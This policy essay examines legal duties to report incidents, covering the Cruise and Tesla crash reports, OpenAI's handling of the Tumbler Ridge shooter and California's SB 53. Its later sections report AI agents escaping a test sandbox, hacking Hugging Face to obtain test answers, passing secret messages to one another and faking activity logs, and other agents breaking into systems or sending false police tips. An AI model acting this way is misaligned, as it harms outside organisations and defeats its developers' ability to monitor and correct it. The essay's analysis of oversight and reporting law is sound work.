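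Cruise first offered to pay the CPUC $75,000. A judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer. Claims Journal (2024) described $112,500 as the maximum penalty. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also cited a law that allows penalties of up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day as a separate offence, so the total could have reached $1.5 million. But that law applies only to public utilities, and only where no other penalty exists, so it may not have covered Cruise.

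The CPUC's rules also forbid misleading omissions, so it did not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. The criminal charge required intent, but prosecutors agreed not to pursue it if Cruise paid the fine, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually for three years. They gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees it had identified as responsible.

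The daily limit on penalties may explain most of the difference between NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty and the $139 million maximum. Cruise's first report was incomplete for 31 days and its second for 23. At the current daily limit, 54 days of violations would cost just over $1.5 million. The agreement does not show how the two sides chose that amount, and it also settled any penalties for four other reports that Cruise had to correct. Cruise also had to meet NHTSA every quarter and report regularly on its software updates, its traffic violations and the miles its cars drove in each zip code.

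The fines totaled $2,112,500. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise paid the injured woman almost four times as much, $8 million, in a settlement. Cruise also stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024), and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise's robotaxi business, so the fines equaled about 0.02% of that spending. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

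Not all of the loss can be attributed to the false report. A car that drags someone under it is dangerous however honestly the company describes the crash, so the DMV might have suspended the permits anyway. General Motors blamed the closure on the cost of expanding the business and on growing competition. But Local News Matters reported that when the DMV suspended the permits, it criticised Cruise for failing to disclose the facts fully and immediately. The omission probably made the suspension more likely and the permits harder to get back.

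### Why the regulators could act

The crash badly injured a woman on a city street, and journalists were writing about it by the next day. Cruise could therefore hide how bad the crash was, but not that it had happened. An injured person can also sue, which gives the company another reason to expect the facts to come out.

The video established what the car had done, and NHTSA and the CPUC could both demand it from Cruise. The reporting form required post-crash details, so leaving out the dragging was clearly a violation. By contrast, a company that reports CSAM can legally omit most of what the police need.

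An incident at an AI developer may be much less visible than a car crash. If a model evades its safeguards during an internal test, people outside the company may never hear of it. A regulator can't ask for the right logs unless it knows that something happened.

The permits mattered more than any of the fines because Cruise could not run its business without them. Whether that kind of threat makes a company honest depends on how the regulator treats companies that own up. Let *V* be the value of the business, *s* the chance of losing the licence after an honest report, *t* the chance of losing it if the regulator discovers a concealed incident, *p* the chance of discovery and *F* the fine for concealment. A company that cares only about money reports honestly when

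*s* × *V* < *p* × (*F* + *t* × *V*)

If *V* is billions of dollars and *F* is a few million, the fine barely matters and the condition is roughly *s* < *p* × *t*. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of losing its licence if it reports an incident honestly and an 80% chance if it is caught concealing one. Honesty is then the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 25%. But if the regulator would withdraw the licence in either case, the company does better to conceal the incident unless discovery is almost certain. The power to withdraw a licence therefore encourages honest reports only if regulators are clearly more lenient with companies that make them.

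Suspending a fleet of 950 cars is also easier than suspending a product that millions of people rely on. A regulator might hesitate to withdraw a widely used AI model over a misleading report, and companies would know that. A narrower sanction, such as barring a developer from releasing its next model until it has corrected its reports, would be easier to impose. The state laws on frontier developers rely on fines instead of licences.

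### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's other known inquiry into compliance with the order concerns Tesla. The company does not need a special permit to sell driver assistance, because a human is supposed to be driving, so NHTSA cannot threaten it with the sanction that stopped Cruise.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. The order had generally required such reports within one or five days of notice. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it told NHTSA it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

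The following month, NHTSA listed about 120 reports in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash. The agency also asked for a list of any system outages that had affected reporting since August 2021. Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to reply. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a fine or any other outcome.

If Tesla had filed 120 reports six weeks late, the daily penalties would reach the $139 million maximum. But the deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash, not when the crash happens. Tesla had described its source for some of the reports as an "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it found those crashes by searching its own data. If the fault did keep the information from reaching Tesla, some of the reports may have been on time.

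Even under a broad definition of notice, a company whose detection system breaks down can end up with more time to report than one whose system works. NHTSA can reduce this problem by asking what went wrong and when, but it then depends on the company's own account of the failure. A rule that required companies to keep their detection systems working and to report long outages would make the failure a violation.

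NHTSA could spot these delays because the reports showed when the crashes happened. Crashes that Tesla never reported are harder to find. NHTSA had received information about customer claims describing crashes that happened while Autopilot or Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was engaged and that Tesla might not have reported. It therefore asked Tesla to search its complaints and warranty claims and list any reportable crashes it had missed.

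## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an AI company that knew of a dangerous user

Cruise and Tesla had to report what their own cars did. An AI company can also learn that a user may hurt someone, which makes it much more like an ordinary witness. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. Eight months later the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report her, and the main Canadian bill on chatbots since then would not clearly create one.

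### What OpenAI knew and what it did

Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Journal. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some of them saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to contact Canadian police. OpenAI's policy allowed this only if the account showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the radio website SeekYourSounds. The company decided that the account did not meet this standard.

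It is unclear who made that decision. OpenAI said it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, but found that it did not meet the company's threshold (Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026)). British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that safety staff recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled them. The lawsuit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has tested the claim. Both accounts could be true, because managers may have read the threshold more strictly than their staff did. Outsiders cannot tell who read it correctly, because nobody has published the conversations and OpenAI refused to give them to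 the province (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026)).

Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had announced her name (CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)).

On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five children and an education assistant at her former school before killing herself. The next day OpenAI met with provincial officials, as arranged before the shooting. The province says the company did not mention her account at the meeting and asked for a contact at the RCMP a day later. The OpenAI employees at the meeting may not have known about the account. OpenAI then gave the police information about her use of ChatGPT, including the second account.

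### What the law required

Giansante writes that no clear legal framework required AI companies in Canada to alert the authorities to dangerous behaviour. Canadian criminal law requires people to report planned treason, but it has no general duty to report planned crimes. Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to tell the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. A company with firm evidence was therefore largely free under the law to decide whether to tell the police.

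United States law was similar. The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material does not cover planned shootings. Another federal law allows but does not require companies that store messages to disclose them to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, requires witnesses to report only certain crimes against children under 14.

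Germany's duty to report planned crimes comes closer to applying here, because it covers credible information about a planned murder. But even this duty might not have applied in June 2025, since public descriptions of the conversations mention violent scenarios but no definite plan.

A man in Bellingham, Washington, may have known much more. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to murder. They allege that he discussed preparations with Van Rootselaar online from November 2025 until the day of the attack, and that when she asked whether he would report her, he assured her he would tell no one. Washington's witness law covers preparations for a violent offence, though a court would have to decide whether reading messages about preparations counts as witnessing them. Prosecutors have little reason to test this in court, because conspiracy to murder is a far more serious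 charge than failing to report.

### The duty of therapists to protect others

The closest American precedent for a duty on OpenAI concerns a therapist. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

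Her parents sued the university. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists who determine that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if, by the standards of their profession, they should have recognized the danger. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, one of the exceptions to the rule that strangers need not help.

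California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Therapists there can now be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. They are not liable if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have their own versions of the duty, but the Supreme Court of Texas refused in 1999 to adopt a duty to warn.

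Extending *Tarasoff* to an AI company would be a considerable step. A therapist examines a patient and is trained to judge how dangerous that patient is, while a company's reviewer reads some messages from a stranger. There may also have been no identifiable victim before the attack. In 1980 California's Supreme Court held that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there.

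On the other hand, many people confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI employed staff to assess the danger. British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis. If a court found that the chatbot had made the violence more likely, the families might not need to rely on *Tarasoff*, because the common law already imposes greater duties on those who help to create a danger.

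### Referrals and lawsuits since the shooting

In February 2026 OpenAI told the Canadian government that under its revised policy it would report exchanges like Van Rootselaar's. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police. In April Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). The total therefore doesn't show whether referrals have risen or how many concerned planned violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, which may help (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

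Victims' families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own lawsuit in California later that month. OpenAI has asked the court there to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. If any of the plaintiffs win, judges will have created something close to a duty to notify the authorities, enforced through damages.

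### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government has proposed rules for chatbots and social media in Bill C-34. The first version of the bill has three provisions that are relevant to a case like this one.

| Section | Trigger | What the chatbot company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury | Interrupt the chat immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff |
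| 52 | Same as section 51 | Take any further measures that regulations require |
| 58 | The company runs a regulated chatbot | Tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, if any, to decide whether to notify the police, and how often and in what circumstances it did so |

The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day counts separately. A company that defies the regulator's orders or misleads it can be fined up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. These penalties are far larger than any for silence under an American witness law, but none applies merely because a company failed to call the police. Unless the government adds a duty to do so by regulation, a company can interrupt the chat and describe its policy truthfully without telling anyone about the user.

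The disclosure rule also requires a company to list only the notifications it made, not those it considered and rejected. The regulator would have learned OpenAI's threshold, but not that a dozen employees had debated whether one account met it. The bill lets employees who raise concerns ask the regulator to keep their identity secret, but only if they are in Canada. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI made its decision in the United States. Legislators could require companies to report how many accounts they banned for violence without telling the police, and could open the confidentiality procedure to employees anywhere.

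Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). Eby has called for a national threshold for reports by AI companies. A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass.

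### Could a call have prevented the attack?

British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Making a call takes a company almost no effort, and the reviewers had none of a bystander's usual excuses, since they were in no danger and had time to consult colleagues. Giansante adds that banks must already report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, so requiring a company to report its customers would not be new.

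But the police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. The planning that US prosecutors describe began in November, five months after OpenAI banned her. If OpenAI had reported her in June, the police would probably have visited her again rather than arrested her.

A warning to police about her conversations might still have mattered later. Police had once seized guns from the home and then returned them to their lawful owner, about a month before the shooting according to a relative. The warning could have changed the decision to return them. Whether she used any of those guns is disputed, so it is plausible but unproven that a call could have prevented the attack.

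### Why most alerts would be false

The strongest practical objection to a duty to notify the police is that attackers are very rare. Let *b* be the share of users who are planning an attack, *d* the chance that a detector flags one of them, and *f* the chance that it flags anyone else. The share of alerts that are correct is

(*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Staff review every alert and dismiss 99% of the false ones, but also 10% of the real ones. These numbers are invented, and real detectors may be much less accurate.

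| | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share who are planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the detector flags | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Users whom staff still suspect | 89 | About 1,000 | 8% |

If the company sent every alert to the police, about 999 in 1,000 would be false. Staff review would reduce that to about 11 in 12. Many people would accept a thousand unnecessary visits to find 89 attackers, but few police forces could handle a hundred thousand. The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If they dismissed only 90% of the false alerts, more than 99% of the reports sent to the police would still be false.

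A duty to report should therefore begin only after a person has read the conversation. Heavy fines for failing to report would push companies to report material nobody has checked, as happened when Amazon reported a million images. The police currently receive far fewer reports from OpenAI, which made 200 referrals in three months, or about two a day worldwide.

### Private conversations and users in crisis

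False alarms also harm the people who are reported. OpenAI has said it avoids over-enforcing its policies partly because a police visit can be distressing. Such a visit can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or confused. People who expect one may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help, and some might switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

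A correct report also has serious consequences for the user. In October 2026, a Florida woman faced a second-degree felony charge after Anthropic told the police about violent ideas she had described to its chatbot, Claude, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Supporters of reporting can call this an early intervention, and critics can object that she may never have acted on the ideas, but nobody can know which side is right.

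Reporting users also requires monitoring them. An Epoch Times opinion piece on Bill C-34 warns about chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. The bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler. But a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless software checks every conversation for such statements. Software checks are less intrusive than having staff read the conversations, as long as the findings go no further. A duty to notify the police would remove that limit, and courts might then treat the monitoring as a government search. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill's effect on constitutional rights, already lists protection from unreasonable searches among the rights involved.

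### Platforms as the new Samaritans

*The Digital Samaritans* anticipated much of this in 2020. It argues that machines may become able to calculate that someone nearby is very probably in danger, and that decisions about when to help could then pass almost entirely from the law to the platforms. In June 2025, OpenAI's policy played the role of a witness statute. It set what would trigger a report, how much the company had to know and who would receive the report, and the company could change any of these at any time.

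A witness statute would be a poor model to copy directly, because most of the American laws apply only to people who know of the danger, and a detector produces only probabilities. A reviewer who thinks there is an 8% chance of an attack does not know that anyone is in danger. A law for AI companies would have to specify how much suspicion requires a report.

One possible threshold is in Bill C-34, whose disclosure rule refers to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is much lower than OpenAI's threshold of imminent and credible risk. If Parliament required companies to notify the police whenever content met the bill's threshold, a company that had banned a user over conversations about gun violence, after some staff had urged a referral, would find it hard to justify not reporting that user. The duty would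 probably also require companies to report many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

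## California's reporting law and the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face

Five months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. California already had a law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this one. The problem was the conditions that trigger the duty to report, as it had been in the cases of the onlookers in Richmond and Cardinal Barbarin.

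### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. The table below follows the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

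| Part of the duty | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| People bound | Frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Knowledge standard | The developer has discovered the incident |
| Recipient | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger |
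| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Excuses | None for self-incrimination. Developers may follow an approved federal reporting rule instead, and the act gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |

Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. A developer must report if someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and this causes death or injury. It must also report losing control of a model if that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident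 must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The remaining kind of incident is deception, which can be reportable even if it harms no one. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

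The duty to report covers more developers than the fine does. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the act doesn't fine it for failing to. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, and its size depends on how serious the violation was. The developer in the earlier example, which expected an honest report to cost it $5 million, would lose less by paying even the maximum fine.

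A report need only give the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's own internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas carmakers must update their crash reports. SB 53 does ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a report that left out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise's crash report did.

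The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary without company names. This confidentiality should make reporting less damaging to developers, because customers and rivals will not normally see what they have admitted. But the act has no safe harbour, so the Attorney General could use a report against the company that sent it.

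Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The act protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has no incident to report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal that accepts confidential reports from both developers and the public.

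### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

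The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York's shorter deadline therefore makes no difference to an incident that California's law doesn't cover. The Illinois audits could matter more if auditors look at the incidents a company decided not to report.

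### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned a different part of the act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

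OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure a model's ability to work alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

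The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty is known to have been imposed. The Midas Project could not take the matter further under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce. In France, by contrast, the former scouts took Cardinal Barbarin to court themselves after prosecutors had dropped the case.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company writes for itself. OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. It had similarly set and applied its own threshold for calling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the accusation "especially embarrassing" for OpenAI because SB 53 requires so little.

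### The attack and who disclosed it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. Hundreds of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, got out onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

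Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried it out. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Five days is well within SB 53's 15-day limit, so the law would not have brought the news out any sooner. But OpenAI spoke publicly only after Hugging Face had, so, as with Cruise's crash, someone outside the company already knew something had gone wrong. KQED asked how often models under development had misbehaved at companies that chose not to disclose it, and nobody in government could answer.

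It is also unclear when the 15 days would have started. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Under SB 53, the period starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, a word the law doesn't define. Under the federal order on crashes, the reporting period starts with any notice, confirmed or not. By that standard, the signs in May might have been enough to start it.

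AI models can delay the discovery of an incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, examined the incident together and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. A developer that relies on logs may discover an incident only if the model has recorded it honestly, whereas a witness's duty to report doesn't usually depend on what the attacker chooses to reveal.

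### Applying the four categories

Arnold and Llerena tested the attack against each part of the definition. Three of the four categories were easy to rule out.

- **Access to model weights.** Nobody was hurt, so it would not matter if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights.
- **Catastrophic harm.** An AI cyberattack without human oversight is one of the events the act has in mind, but this one did not come close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
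- **Loss of control.** OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents, but without a death or injury it had nothing to report.

That left deception, which has three conditions. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. It was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which METR and Redwood described in late August, make this condition much easier to meet, because faking logs is a very clear way to deceive a developer's monitoring.

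The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting. It was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, as Arnold and Llerena note, or, as far as anyone has said, to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. KQED therefore read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

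The third condition, that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage is far less severe than the disasters the act describes. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm its actions could cause.

One could reasonably reply that if an incident had to cause great harm to demonstrate a greater risk, the deception category would add almost nothing to the catastrophic harm category. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the act names. A court could decide this either way.

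The uncertainty itself favours silence, because all three conditions must hold at once. Suppose a company's lawyers think a court would find them met with chances of 70%, 80% and 30%. If the three questions are independent, the chance that the company had a duty to report is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.168

or about 17%. Even if the Attorney General were certain to sue and to win the maximum fine whenever the duty applied, the expected penalty for silence would be $168,000. With a one in ten chance of a lawsuit it would be $16,800. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the first two. If the faked logs raised the first chance to 95%, the total would still be only 23%.

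Under the definition, a developer must also know whether a model was being deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it reports. Settling these questions may take months of outside analysis. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require developers to have it first. NHTSA avoids the problem by requiring companies to send whatever they know within five days and explain what is missing.

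The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a date and a short summary would not answer, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's public account was already more detailed than SB 53 would have required.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

On 10 August the privacy and consumer protection committee of California's State Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, so the state may have relied on incomplete evidence in judging whether the deception category applied.

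A spokesperson for the office later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all the cybersecurity incidents that AI companies have. This is a fair point about ordinary incidents, because large technology companies deal with stolen passwords and minor break-ins all the time, and a small state office could end up like NCMEC, with more reports than it can use. But a law could exclude those incidents and still cover attacks carried out by an AI model.

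The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also called it "no secret" that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report.

Confidentiality makes her doubt hard to resolve. The first yearly summary is due in 2027, but a total of zero reports would not show whether developers had no reportable incidents or decided that doubtful cases did not count. Researchers face the same difficulty with Vermont's lack of recorded prosecutions. California could find out more easily, though, because it knows which few companies to ask.

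Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, and later told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna preferred a federal law.

There is no such law yet. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also has a law on leaks of personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour exposes no data and harms no investors or consumers.

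### More incidents, and a state lawsuit

The Hugging Face attack was one of several such incidents. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

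Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups, lists several more incidents. OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health database and tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The groups are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's general law on unfair business practices. They could not have sued under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

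By early September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of OpenAI. He had unusual leverage over the company because he was one of the officials who approved its 2025 restructuring. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), citing Politico, reports that he approved it under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state consumer protection, data security and privacy laws.

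At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena sought more details about the models' security and their risks.

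California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. Those laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a fine. They also let the state act without first proving that the attack was a critical safety incident.

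According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no reporting law had brought to light. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Many of these incidents may have been trivial, but others were probably the kind of near miss that a regulator most needs to know about.

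The state says it still lacks most of the details. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents the company knows of, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop, which reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), asked the company for comment. If the accusation is true, OpenAI has been slower to answer the state than Cruise was to hand over its video. Bonta also has a harder task than the regulators in the Cruise case, who knew which recording to ask for.

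The lawsuit's account of the danger is in tension with Snow's finding in August. According to the lawsuit, a future loss of control could endanger any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection. A developer that believed this about its own model would find it hard to argue that the attack had not revealed a greater catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it became the first large AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and protect their systems better throughout development. A duty to monitor would deal with the weakness in the word "discovers", because a developer could no longer avoid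 the deadline by failing to look for incidents.

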